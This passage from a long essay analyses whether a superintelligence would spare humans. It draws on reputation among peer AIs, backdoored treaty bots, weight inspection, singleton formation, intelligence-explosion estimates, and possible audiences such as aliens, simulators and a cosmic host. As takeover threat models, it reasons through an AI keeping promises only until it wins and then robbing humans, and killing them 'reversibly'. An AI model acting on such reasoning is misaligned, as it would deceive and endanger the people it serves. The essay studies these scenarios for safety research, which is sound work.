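Of these ideas, Assadi is most intrigued by what he calls a "treaty bot", an AI that the parties to an agreement build to enforce it. He warns that one builder could secretly add a weakness or a backdoor. Less sophisticated parties might be unable to design the bot or inspect it properly.

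Research on backdoors makes sabotage a serious worry, but it also suggests a partial defence. Two builders training an AI together can jointly generate random numbers so that neither controls the result, then check every later step of the training. They could also hand over power to the AI gradually, so that neither would lose everything if it turned out to be sabotaged. This should work best for builders of similar ability, because a much less capable builder may approve a design whose flaws it can't see.

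Yudkowsky and Soares think humans would be in that weaker position. People probably couldn't propose a trustworthy design or tell which of an AI's proposals would cheat them. A jointly built AI would therefore protect humans only if one of its stronger builders wanted it to. It would also make the builders' past treatment of humans matter less, because neither builder would need to trust the other's character.

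### The danger of opening one's mind

An AI might also refuse to let others inspect its weights, because they could reveal its scientific knowledge, its military plans and the worst deal it would accept. Assadi notes that even rational parties may be unable to prove how capable they are without giving up a strategic advantage.

A peer with a copy of an AI's weights could practise negotiating against the copy thousands of times and keep the argument that worked best. It could also search for inputs that make the AI malfunction. In 2023, researchers used the weights of open models to find strings of text that overcame the models' safety training, and some of these strings worked on closed models too. An AI can't tell what a peer could do with its mind if it doesn't know how capable the peer is. The inspector may also be at risk, because a hostile AI could fill its own mind with material designed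 to mislead or manipulate whoever examined it.

Some techniques reduce these dangers. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes a way for auditors to test a model without seeing it and without showing its developer the tests. Two AIs could use something similar, or rely on zero-knowledge proofs. But such a proof needs an exact statement, like "this model wrote this answer", and "this AI will never betray me" is too vague. A peer would often learn the most about an AI's values from the inspections that leave the AI most exposed. The AI's past conduct may already be public, though, so a peer can learn from that without seeing inside its mind.

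### Combining an inspection with a record

A peer that can inspect an AI only imperfectly should combine what it finds with the AI's record. In an earlier example, a peer that expected few AIs to keep deals selectively put the chance of fair treatment at 70%, falling to 25% if the AI had betrayed humans. Suppose the chance stays at 70% if the AI spares humans, since a cheat might spare them too.

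Now the AI passes a test by the peer that gives the wrong result 10% of the time, both for fair AIs and for cheats. A fair AI is nine times as likely to pass as a cheat, so passing multiplies the odds of fair treatment by nine. The odds rise from 7:3 to 63:3 (about 95%) for an AI that spared humans, and from 1:3 to 9:3 (75%) for one that betrayed them. More accurate tests bring the two chances closer together.

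| Error rate of the test | Chance of fair treatment if the AI spared humans | Chance if it betrayed them | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 70% | 25% | 45 |
| 20% | 90.3% | 57.1% | 33 |
| 10% | 95.5% | 75.0% | 20 |
| 1% | 99.57% | 97.06% | 2.5 |
| 0.1% | 99.96% | 99.70% | 0.26 |

A betrayal therefore reduces trust in the AI much less when inspection is accurate. But in the last two rows, an AI that betrayed humans is still about seven times as likely to cheat as one that spared them, which can matter when a lot is at stake. Suppose the peer gains 1 unit from a fair deal and loses 100 if the AI cheats. It should accept only if the chance of cheating is below about 1%. If its test errs 1% of the time, it would deal with an AI that had spared humans and refuse one that had betrayed them. If the test errs 0.1% of the time, it would deal with both. At that same error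 rate, it would again refuse the betrayer if it stood to lose 1,000 units.

Even a small difference in trust could be enough to keep humans alive. In the first illustration of when sparing humans is worthwhile, keeping them alive took one billionth of the AI's resources, and both the chance of meeting a peer and the loss from its refusal were 1%. The AI then did better by sparing humans if betraying them raised the peer's chance of refusing by more than 0.001 percentage points. If each percentage point of lost trust adds one percentage point to the chance of refusal, an AI that expected to pass the test could ignore its record with humans only if the test's error rate was below about four in a million. If the peer expected many selective deal-keepers, as in the other earlier example, an error rate of about one in 8,000 would be low enough.

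Apollo's detector is far from either figure, but superintelligences might reach them by using many different tests. If two tests each miss 1% of cheats, and their errors are independent, a cheat has a one-in-10,000 chance of passing both. But a well-hidden backdoor could get past every test. If one cheat in a hundred had such a backdoor, even an otherwise perfect inspection would pass 1% of cheats, and the record would matter about as much as it does in the 1% row. A cheat that careful, though, might also have spared humans to keep its record clean.

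### Records of minds that can change

An inspection shows an AI's code and values at one moment. The AI might sincerely intend to keep an agreement today but rewrite itself next year. A record of its behavior could cover many years and earlier versions, including times when it would have gained by changing its values.

An AI that breaks a promise to humans may have sincerely accepted the bargain when it was young, then lost interest as it grew. A peer would then learn that this AI's commitments don't reliably survive its own improvement. That should worry strong peers as well as weak ones, because the AI might outgrow its next promise in the same way. By contrast, an AI that keeps deals selectively would have planned from the start to cheat only the weak.

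Rewriting can also make an AI's record out of date. An AI that had betrayed humans might remove whatever caused the betrayal and let its peers check the repair. If they could check it thoroughly, they would have little reason to fear the repaired AI. But forgiving every repaired AI would reopen GuardBot's loophole. Peers could close it by holding each version responsible for what earlier versions did, much as a company that takes over another may inherit its debts.

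### What trading agents use today

Designers of AI agents have begun to face a much simpler version of this problem, because agents may need to buy services from strangers. ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025 for agents that use the Ethereum blockchain, defines three registries. One identifies each agent, another stores clients' feedback, and the third stores the results of independent checks on agents' work. Those checks can use repeated runs of the work, zero-knowledge proofs or hardware attestation. Its designers recommend stronger checks for high-stakes tasks, such as diagnosing a disease, than for low-stakes ones, such as ordering a pizza.

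Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, relies more on technical proof. Users sign digital "mandates" that state what an agent may buy, so a seller can verify that a person authorised the purchase. The mandate doesn't show whether the agent is honest in other ways.

Neither standard requires agents to prove that they have good values. The proofs establish who an agent is, what it may do or whether it did a particular job correctly, and feedback helps strangers judge how it is likely to behave. Superintelligences might use proofs and records in the same way. But client feedback mostly describes how an agent treats its customers. If superintelligences kept similar records, an AI could rob humans and still have an excellent rating, unless its peers chose to count what it did to outsiders.

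## What happens if a single AI ends up in control?

Proofs of honesty and good ratings are useful to an AI only while it has peers to impress. If it became a singleton, it would have none left on Earth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. Others therefore can't punish it by force, and refusing to trade with it wouldn't achieve much because it can take what they won't sell.

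Bostrom lists the checks that a bad government normally faces. Neighbours may invade, citizens may leave, and more successful societies nearby may inspire reform. A singleton would face none of these. In the earlier formula for when sparing humans is worthwhile, the chance of meeting a peer that matters would fall to zero, unless the AI expected to meet one beyond Earth. If the chance were zero, the benefit to its reputation would not justify using even a billionth of its resources to spare humans.

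A singleton can, however, contain many independent agents with different goals, who may choose its policies themselves. Bostrom counts a democratic world republic as a singleton, as well as a world dictatorship. If AIs were voters in such a republic, they could still oppose robbing humans for fear of being robbed next. Humans lose this protection if one AI makes all the decisions, or if every AI with a say wants the same thing.

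### From many AIs to one

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a breakthrough could give one AI enough of a lead to dominate its competitors and control the world. Assadi accepts that his case for property rights would then fail, because the AI would not need the existing economy and no other agents would be left to draw a lesson from it robbing humans. He writes that an AI able to kill all humans by itself and develop nanotechnology in three days would have no instrumental reason not to steal everything.

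Several AIs could also become one by agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the AIs might build a single successor to represent their combined goals, or fuse their minds to avoid wasteful competition. Each AI can refuse to join with one that has betrayed humans, but only until they merge. After that, humans would be safe only if the merged AI's own goals protected them.

The negotiations before a merger could therefore matter a great deal. If one of the AIs cared slightly about humans, it could ask for a billionth of the joint resources to keep them alive, and the others would be very unlikely to reject the merger over so little. If the AIs could trust their successor to honour the terms, the agreement would protect humans for much longer than the AIs' concern for their reputations would.

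AIs might also keep separate minds but bind themselves so tightly by treaty that they act as one. Bostrom describes how a shared moral code could have this effect if it requires followers to favour one another over everyone else. Once enough agents follow the code and can check on each other, outsiders do better by joining, and it may spread to everyone. GuardBot, which cooperates only with programs that would cooperate with the helpless, follows a code of this kind. If every AI adopted a version of it, humans would be safe under the resulting singleton. But a code that required AIs to divide human property among themselves and shun any AI that objected could spread in the same way.

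Other AIs would have to cooperate closely to punish one that betrayed humans. If they can do that, they may also be able to divide the Earth among themselves and stop competing. So humans need AIs that cooperate well enough to enforce a rule but not so well that they become a single agent. Assadi expects AIs to stay within this range, but they could become a single agent if they found a reliable way to make binding promises, and they would have strong reasons to look for one.

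### Good conduct until victory

An AI that expects to become a singleton by outgrowing its rivals needs its reputation only until it wins. Nobody can respond to what it does after that, so it can break promises it had kept until then. The same problem arises in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round.

Most AIs in that position would not be certain of winning, however, and their doubt gives humans some protection. Suppose an AI can rob humans now or wait until it has won. Robbing them now would let it use their property sooner, which is worth 0.1% of the resources it expects to have in the end. If it never becomes a singleton, its peers will hold the robbery against it, and it will lose 20% of its resources. If it does become a singleton, it will lose nothing. Let *w* be the chance that it wins. Robbing humans now pays only if

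(1 − *w*) × 20% < 0.1%,

which means that *w* must be above 99.5%. An AI that was 90% sure of winning would lose 2% on average, 20 times what it stood to gain. At 99% it would still lose twice as much as it gained. Only at something like 99.9% would it rob humans without waiting.

But the AI has only delayed taking the property until after it has won, when it can do so without losing anything. Humans who had watched it keep its word for years would have learned little about what it would do next. This is another case of pooling, because an AI that meant to keep its promises forever would have behaved the same way until then.

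Other AIs would understand this too. As one AI came closer to victory, they would have reason to stop making long-term agreements with it, however good its record, so its reputation would be worth less to it. If the possible loss shrank from 20% to 2%, the AI would rob humans once it was more than 95% sure of winning.

A robbery could also affect who wins. Suppose the AI would get everything if it won and a tenth if it lost. If robbing humans led its rivals to unite and cut its chance of winning by one percentage point, the AI would lose 0.9% of everything on average. That is nine times what it would gain by robbing them early, so it would wait even if it was 99.9% sure of winning. But if seizing human factories and data centres raised its chance of winning by one point, it would have an equally strong reason to seize them. Humans might therefore be in more danger during a close contest between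 AIs than in the years before it.

### Would copies of the AI object?

A single AI in control might run as separate copies on millions of computers. If some copies robbed humans, others might in principle think worse of those copies.

Yudkowsky and Soares count copies of an AI as one AI if they all work toward the same end. In a footnote to *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, they use "a single AI" for any collection of AI machinery, however large, whose parts don't seriously compete with one another. They think whether to call the copies one AI or many is probably more a question of words than substance, since AIs are not evolved organisms with clear boundaries between individuals.

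Their definition fits this question because a copy with the same goal would have no reason to penalise another for harming humans. It would have done the same in the other's place, so it learns nothing new about the other's character from the robbery, and the stolen resources serve its own goal too. It need not fear being robbed next, because it loses nothing it values if another copy takes its computers and puts them to better use.

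Copies of an AI could still become rivals if each copy has a goal that refers to that copy. An AI that wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible can make copies that all want the same thing. But if it wants to *own* as many paperclips as possible, each copy will want them for itself. Copies might also come to want different things as they learn from different experiences.

Even rival copies would probably not be shocked by a betrayal of humans, since each could guess from its own inclinations what the others would do. They might worry more about the precedent, because copies start out about equally strong and any of them could end up in the next minority. But an AI that foresaw such conflicts would try to give its copies goals that did not conflict, and it could watch for copies whose goals changed.

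### How likely is a singleton?

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the growth of human organisation from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international institutions. He expected better surveillance and lie detection to help, though cryptography could make centralised control harder. His estimate has no deadline and covers every kind of singleton, including democratic ones, so it is much broader than a prediction that one AI will take over. Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether one AI will take over "a hard call". They add that a plan to protect humans is unpromising if it requires several AIs that struggle to coordinate.

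One AI would be most likely to pull ahead if each improvement in AI helped AIs make the next one. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth call this process a *software intelligence explosion* and model it using a branch of growth economics. Assadi, who considers their model the most sophisticated, explains that the result depends on *r*, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time the total research ever done on it doubles.

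Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed supply of chips, and software that is twice as efficient lets them do it twice as fast. Each doubling of total research requires twice as much new work as the one before. If *r* is 2, software becomes four times as efficient during one doubling, so the AIs finish the next one in half the time. If *r* is 0.5, software becomes only about 1.4 times as efficient, and the next doubling takes about 1.4 times as long. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months.

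| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |

If *r* is 2, all later doublings would happen within the second year, until the process reached some limit outside the model. Progress slows down if *r* is below 1.

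Estimates of *r* vary a lot. Assadi reports that reliable measurements, such as those for soybean yields, typically put *r* below 1, although estimates for semiconductors run from 2.5 to 5. Of the software estimates, he considers the one for the chess program Stockfish the most reliable, and it is also the lowest. He puts the chance that *r* has recently been above 1 for AI at about 50%.

But developers have also been adding chips and data. A software intelligence explosion would happen too fast for anyone to build many new chips, and the AIs would have to produce all their own data. They could learn more about chess that way, but not about geography. Assadi therefore puts the chance of an explosion at only 5% to 10%. He separately gives the same range for the risk of human extinction.

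*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and his co-author guess that the explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

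Fast progress could turn a small lead into a large one, though it would not produce a singleton on its own, since several developers might speed up together. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another when its AIs make its research ten times faster. By the time the second developer reaches the same point, the first has made progress that would have taken 30 months at the old speed. If research became only three times faster, the lead would be worth nine months. The second developer could shrink the gap by copying the first one's ideas or stealing its model.

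A lead in AI research also would not automatically give an AI control of factories, armies and power stations. Assadi argues that AIs overtake humans in different skills at very different times, so unless there is an intelligence explosion, they will spend a long period working alongside people and relying on human property law. His examples are from January 2026, when the best models could solve olympiad problems but had trouble booking flights. They are likely to date quickly, but the argument depends only on AIs still lagging in some important skill.

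### Is any developer pulling ahead?

The ranking of the leading AI developers changed quickly in 2026. In July, some sources attributed burnout at Google to a feeling of being one step behind competitors, according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). In August, the research firm SemiAnalysis declared that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab, according to DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* ("Why is Gemini suddenly good again?", 2026). Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Google's fast recovery is evidence that its rivals' lead was not yet decisive.

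It is less clear how much AI contributed to the recovery. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of the new models, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though it also found that AI was automating some parts of the research while humans remained involved. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) cites figures from the report showing that AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code, and that the share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. But about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

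In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent progress and had improved its competitive position, according to Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*. His remarks don't necessarily contradict the October report, because AI could have done a lot of useful work for Google without making the whole research process much faster. The report is better evidence about speed, because its purpose was to assess speed, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining his lab's success. But it can't rule out an acceleration that began after October.

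Experts already disagreed about such evidence in 2025. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a workshop held that July, describes how some observers see AI's growing role in research as a step toward full automation and rapid acceleration, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

AI companies expect their systems to be able to do more than they have yet measured. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduces a joint statement by industry leaders, including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. They say that the leading AI companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", and warn that capabilities could then advance too fast for people to understand or control. Governments and industry may need the option to buy time, but each company faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down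 alone.

Outsiders may also find it hard to tell when one developer starts to pull away. In November, researchers at the evaluation group METR warned that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). They tested public models, but a developer could keep its best research AI to itself and gain a long lead before rivals, or their AIs, knew they had to respond.

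## Could aliens, simulators or unseen AIs be an audience for a lone superintelligence?

An AI that had surpassed every rival on Earth still could not be sure it was alone. It might meet aliens, or AIs that aliens had built. It might be running inside a simulation. If the universe is large enough, other AIs may be deciding how to treat their own makers in places it could never reach. Any of these possibilities might give it a reason to treat humans well.

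### When would it meet aliens?

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates when an expanding civilisation from Earth would meet another one. The paper calls a civilisation "grabby" if it spreads at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it controls, and lasts unless another grabby civilisation displaces it. A superintelligence that tried to use as many galaxies as possible would fit this description.

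Hanson and colleagues start by asking why humans appeared so early. Suppose life has to pass *n* "hard steps" before it produces a civilisation, and each step usually takes much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of passing them all within a time *T* is then proportional to *T*ⁿ. If *n* is 6, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. Some stars will shine for trillions of years, so nearly all civilisations should appear long after ours. They propose that we appeared early because grabby civilisations will eventually fill the universe, and a civilisation like ours can arise only where none of them has arrived yet.

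They estimate *n* from the history of life on Earth, and estimate how often grabby civilisations arise by assuming that our own date is typical. They infer how fast these civilisations expand from the fact that we see none. We would probably see some if they spread slowly, but civilisations spreading at more than half the speed of light would arrive soon after the light that reveals them. The table shows how long a grabby civilisation from Earth would wait to meet another one in two versions of the model.

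| Chance of having met by then | Half the speed of light, *n* = 6 | Three quarters of the speed of light, *n* = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 million years | 6 million years |
| 25% | 488 million years | 188 million years |
| 75% | 2.2 billion years | 882 million years |

These numbers depend on disputed assumptions. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, notes that other researchers have forcefully challenged the idea of hard steps, and his own model does not use it. He finds that machines spreading at a tenth of the speed of light would have filled half the universe by now if they had started in more than roughly one galaxy in a million. Such machines may therefore be extremely rare, although observers like us could exist only in regions they had not reached. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) also gives low figures. Even with a generous assumption about habitability,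 its median bound on the probability of contact is 0.416, which falls to 0.054 if evolution elsewhere takes about as long as it did on Earth. But *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that AIs might expand without changing the sky in ways we would notice, which would make an empty-looking sky weaker evidence about who is out there.

A chance of a few percent would still be enough for an AI deciding whether to give up a billionth of its resources. The wait is a bigger problem. In the first illustration of when sparing humans pays off, the prospect of meeting a peer was worth a thousand times what the AI gave up. If the meeting is 500 million years away, discounting the future by more than about one part in 70 million a year would erase that advantage. An AI that cares only about how much of the universe it ends up with need not discount the future, but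 even a very slight preference for sooner over later would make aliens irrelevant to it.

### What would the aliens know?

The essay on preserving progenitors, discussed earlier, uses the grabby aliens model to argue that an AI should expect to meet peers who might hold the destruction of its makers against it. Those peers would first have to find out about the destruction.

*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) puts the likely distance to such civilisations at around a billion light years. Observers that far away would have to make out events on one small planet from light that left it a billion years earlier. They would be more likely to learn about humans when the two civilisations met, and by then Earth would be deep inside the AI's territory. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 essay on how advanced civilisations might come to share norms, points out that strangers may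 be able to enforce only what they can check at the border. An inspection trip from the border to Earth and back could take a billion years.

The AI could bring living humans to the border instead. That would prove it had humans, but not that it had always kept them or that those at home lived well. It might have grown the visitors from stored genetic records for this purpose. A lifeless Earth wouldn't prove that the AI had killed anyone either, because complex life there would eventually die out without the AI. Hanson and colleagues cite an estimate that Earth will become uninhabitable for complex life in about 1.1 billion years.

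Even if the aliens believed the story, it would be hundreds of millions of years old, and the AI might have rewritten itself many times since. They could learn more from how it had treated weaker life along its frontier. A singleton would have no record of dealing with equals, so its treatment of the weak might be the only history they could judge it by. They might also value that history because it would be dangerous for either side to let a stranger examine its mind.

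It is also unclear how much the AI would lose if aliens refused to deal with it. Hanson and colleagues assume nothing about what happens after two civilisations meet, and mention both war and peaceful borders as possibilities. If both civilisations could defend their borders and had little to trade, a bad reputation would do the AI little harm.

### Could humans tell the aliens first?

*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* proposes that humans use their radio transmitters, while they still control them, to warn aliens that Earth may soon produce a hostile superintelligence and advise them not to run any code it sends. The message would also tell aliens to treat an AI better if it has treated its creators well. In return, humans would apply the same rule to any AI the aliens made.

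The proposed target is the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. An AI could not overtake the message, and if it followed in ships at 90% of the speed of light, the aliens would have about 280,000 years to prepare. The AI would also have to wait about five million years to learn whether anyone in Andromeda had answered, and until then it would have some reason to keep humans alive.

Commenters doubted that anyone would hear. One asked whether a civilisation at our level could receive such a message even at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, but nobody calculated the answer. The same beam would be about 350 billion times weaker at Andromeda. Supporters replied that advanced civilisations would have much larger receivers. Another commenter objected that a warning could help aliens only in the short period between inventing radio and outgrowing such dangers. That objection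 does not affect the rule about creators, because much older civilisations could also apply it.

The promise of reciprocity is weaker than it looks, because humans could reward others only if they stayed in control of their own AI. Aliens would need their own reasons to adopt the rule.

Under the proposal, a future AI would also read about the broadcast in its training data and take aliens more seriously. But a superintelligence could work out how far the signal would carry, and a broadcast too faint for aliens to detect should not change how seriously it takes them.

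A strong enough broadcast would be a record of humanity that the AI could never recall or edit, an advantage the proposal does not mention. If the broadcast described what humans were like and what they considered a good life, aliens who received it could compare it with whatever the AI showed them later.

### Could it be living in a test?

An AI that felt sure it would never meet aliens might still wonder whether it was living in a simulation. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) offers such an AI around 40 arguments for keeping humans alive, several of which rely on Bostrom's *simulation argument*. If advanced civilisations run many simulations of histories like ours, then simulated minds that seem to live now may greatly outnumber real ones. Any mind that seems to live now should therefore consider that it may be simulated.

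Turchin thinks simulators would be especially interested in the first superintelligences. They might want to know how often such AIs go wrong, or an AI might test its successors in a simulated world before trusting them. He puts the chance that the AI is in a simulation at 0.5, the chance that such a simulation is testing its behaviour at 0.1, and the chance that the test is mainly about violence towards its creators at 0.1. Multiplying these gives a 0.5% chance that killing humans would get the AI shut down. Turchin estimates that looking after humans would take less than a millionth of the AI's resources, so it would gain at least 5,000 times what it gave up.

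Simulators would be far better informed than aliens, because they could see everything that happened to humans and forged evidence would not fool them. Turchin adds that a simulation could mislead the AI about the AI's age and power, so that it believed it already ruled a galaxy. An AI that took this possibility seriously could never be sure it had won, so it could not behave well until victory and then safely betray humans.

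But simulators who can see everything can presumably see why the AI is being kind. Turchin writes that a real test of morality would count only generosity that doesn't depend on fear of punishment, so he thinks the evidence for a simulation has to stay weak. An AI that spared humans only as insurance against punishment would fail such a test. His argument therefore works best if the simulators judge only conduct or can't read the AI's motives.

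Donald Hobson, who commented on an early version of the message, also objected that an AI that cares only about the real world should act as if it is in the real world, because nothing it does in a simulation matters to it. If it wants real paperclips, it loses nothing when someone shuts down a simulation full of imaginary ones. Turchin replies that developers may test an AI in a simulation before releasing a copy, so the simulated AI's behaviour could determine whether its copy acts in the real world. He also points out that real aliens could be watching a real AI, which brings back the problems of distance and delay unless the aliens are already nearby.

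The AI also does not know what its testers want. They might be looking for an AI that never wastes resources, or studying how wars between AIs unfold. Suppose it sees a 0.5% chance that killing humans would get it shut down and a 0.4% chance that sparing them would. Sparing humans then reduces its risk of shutdown by 0.1 percentage points, which is 1,000 times the millionth of its resources that it gives up. If the chance of being shut down for sparing them is 0.51% instead, sparing them increases its risk, and it would do better to kill them even if keeping them alive used no resources.

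### Could it cooperate with AIs it will never meet?

Oesterheld, who designed the simulating program described above, argued in 2017 that agents might have reason to cooperate even if they can never affect or observe one another. The idea is now called *evidential cooperation in large worlds*.

Suppose you play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the scores used earlier for programs, against somebody who reasons much as you do. Let *q* be the chance that you both make the same choice. Your expected score is 2*q* if you cooperate and 1 × *q* + 3 × (1 − *q*), or 3 − 2*q*, if you defect. Cooperating has the higher expected score when *q* is above 75%, even though your choice has no effect on the other player's.

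Whether you should act on these numbers depends on your theory of rational choice. Under *causal decision theory*, you should take the action with the best effects. That means defecting, because you can't influence the other player's choice and you gain a point by defecting whatever they do. Under *evidential decision theory*, you should take the action you would be happiest to learn you had taken. That means cooperating if *q* is high enough, because cooperating would be good news about the other player. Under *functional decision theory*, you should choose as if you were deciding what your method of reasoning will recommend wherever anyone uses it. That means cooperating with an exact copy of yourself, but not with someone whose choices match yours for some other reason.

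Applying this to humans takes another step, because an AI that only wants paperclips gains nothing when a distant AI spares its own makers. But suppose an equally powerful AI, somewhere out of reach, cares about people everywhere. This AI would turn a millionth of its resources into paperclips if doing so were correlated with the paperclip AI sparing its makers. If sparing them takes a billionth of the paperclip AI's resources, the paperclip AI comes out ahead, provided it values paperclips it will never see and its choice raises by more than one in 1,000 the chance that the other AI makes them.

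| | A peer it may meet later | A similar AI it can never meet |
|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | Spare humans if this improves the meeting enough | Gives no reason to spare them |
| Evidential decision theory | Spare humans if this is good enough news about the meeting | Spare humans if this is good enough news about what the other AI does |
| Functional decision theory | Spare humans if the peer's response depends on the AI's way of deciding | Spare humans if the two AIs decide in the same way |

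Nobody has to find out what the AI did, so distance, delay and forgery don't matter here. Faking human welfare would also be pointless, because it would be evidence that similar AIs were faking their side of the bargain too.

*What can we say about the cosmic host* notes that the argument supports cooperation only to the extent that civilisations' choices are correlated, and that very different civilisations may reason so differently that the correlation is very weak. An AI that cares about people and one that cares about paperclips may have little in common, even if both are superintelligent.

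A powerful AI has even less reason to think it resembles the weak. It can learn almost nothing about its own choices from whether humans are kind to pigs, for instance. Its choices are better evidence about what other powerful AIs choose, so it has most reason to serve what those AIs care about. Humans benefit only if some of those AIs care about humans. An AI that rules the Earth already knows it is strong. It might treat the weak differently if it had committed to a policy before learning whether it would be strong or weak, since it would then have wanted the strong to be generous.

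### Are there norms for the whole cosmos?

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) groups these possible audiences into a "cosmic host", meaning whatever agents have the preferences and agreements that dominate at the largest scale. These agents might be alien civilisations, simulators, superintelligences or gods. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, partly because an infinite universe would contain infinitely many advanced civilisations.

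Its members might share norms even if they never met. They could come to want similar things as they developed, or each could predict the others' behavior and adjust its own. Suppose one member wants humans to fare well, and another rewards agents it predicts would respect that wish. A superintelligence on Earth might then have a selfish reason to respect it too. Bostrom expects superintelligences to be better than humans at working out what the norms are and why it would be prudent to follow them.

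However, he does not say that the norms would protect humans. He is mainly telling humans to be humble, and he warns that promoting only the welfare of humans and other life on Earth might be "objectionable and unwise". A host could want Earth's superintelligence to treat its peers well, but not care what it did on Earth.

*What can we say about the cosmic host* argues that Bostrom's case depends on several assumptions. Advanced civilisations must be rational in a sense we would recognise and have stable preferences about the whole cosmos, and at least some of them must be able to coordinate. Some of their preferences must give others a reason to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to discover those preferences. The essay also describes civilisations that would make a poor audience. They might hide from everyone else, refuse on principle to interfere, or sleep for billions of years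 until the universe is cold enough for more efficient computing.

Its author also tested how language models respond to the idea. In *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, six AI delegates, each representing a different ethical outlook, drafted constitutions for a superintelligence. One delegate represented cosmic norms, and its voting weight ranged from 0% to 90%. Other models then read the constitutions and answered 30 moral dilemmas in which cosmic norms and ordinary AI ethics supported different choices.

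Claude Opus 4.5 mostly sided with human welfare and GPT-5.1 with reducing suffering, whatever the constitution recommended. Gemini 3 Pro was easier to steer and chose the cosmic option more often when the constitution favoured it. According to *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, Gemini was about as steerable when the constitution left out aliens and simulations and contained little besides decision theory. Newer models have replaced all three, and most of the tests had only three runs.

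The results give little reason to hope that a cosmic audience would protect humans. The constitution that assumed a 90% chance of a cosmic host gave human welfare much less weight than the one that assumed 10%, and Gemini also shifted toward giving it less weight. A model can therefore take distant observers seriously and conclude that humans matter less. The dilemmas deliberately set humans against the cosmos, though, so they don't show how often the two would conflict.

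### Would distant observers prefer ruthlessness?

All these arguments depend on distant observers preferring that an AI spare its makers. The observers might instead admire efficiency or see restraint as weakness. The essay on preserving progenitors concedes that an AI using evidential decision theory could be tempted to kill humans, because it might take the killing as evidence that it is a ruthless agent and expect ruthless agents to survive.

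Bostrom also finds the question open. He points out that most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. An AI that shares human values might therefore be easier to bargain with than one that always wants more, which gives the host a reason to prefer it. But if AIs that escape their makers' control generally end up with the same goal and make up most of the host, they might welcome another AI like themselves and see one that kept its makers alive as an outsider.

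Ruthless AIs would gain only a tiny head start in expanding through space, so speed gives little reason to expect that the AIs others meet will be ruthless. Redwood Research estimated that sparing humans would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month, which would leave its frontier less than one light-month behind after 500 million years. Ruthless AIs could still be in the majority if most civilisations fail to control the AIs they build.

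The effect of such an audience depends heavily on how evenly matched these possibilities are. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that some peers would be two percentage points more likely to refuse an AI that had wronged humans, and the rest two points less likely. With a 1% chance of meeting a peer and 1% of its resources at stake, the AI would give up a billionth of its resources to spare humans only if it thought more than 50.025% of peers would be more likely to refuse. If it thought fewer than half would be, the audience would be a reason to kill humans.

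There is some reason to expect that a slight majority of these possible observers would want a superintelligence to treat humans well. Anyone who might one day be the weaker party has reason to prefer neighbours that leave the weak alone, and it is harder to see why many strangers would want a ruthless one. But this is a guess about minds nobody has met, and a superintelligence might have evidence against it.

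The earlier argument was that an uncertain AI should wait because killing humans can't be undone. That could protect humans for a very long time, since the AI might not learn what aliens prefer for hundreds of millions of years, and simulators might never reveal their preferences. But the AI could instead store human genomes and brain scans, kill everyone, and bring them back if some observer turned out to care. Turchin's own message has a section headed "Kill us in reversible way".

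### How well would humans have to live?

If a superintelligence spared humans, they could live well on a tiny share of its resources. Turchin calculates that a millionth of a galaxy's resources would give humanity the energy of 100,000 stars. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, which presents an argument by Yudkowsky, puts the share of the Sun's light that falls on Earth at about 0.000000045%. It compares asking for this light to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which he would refuse. Even a very small request can fail if the other party has no reason to grant it. An audience might provide a reason, but the AI would then give only as much as the audience required.

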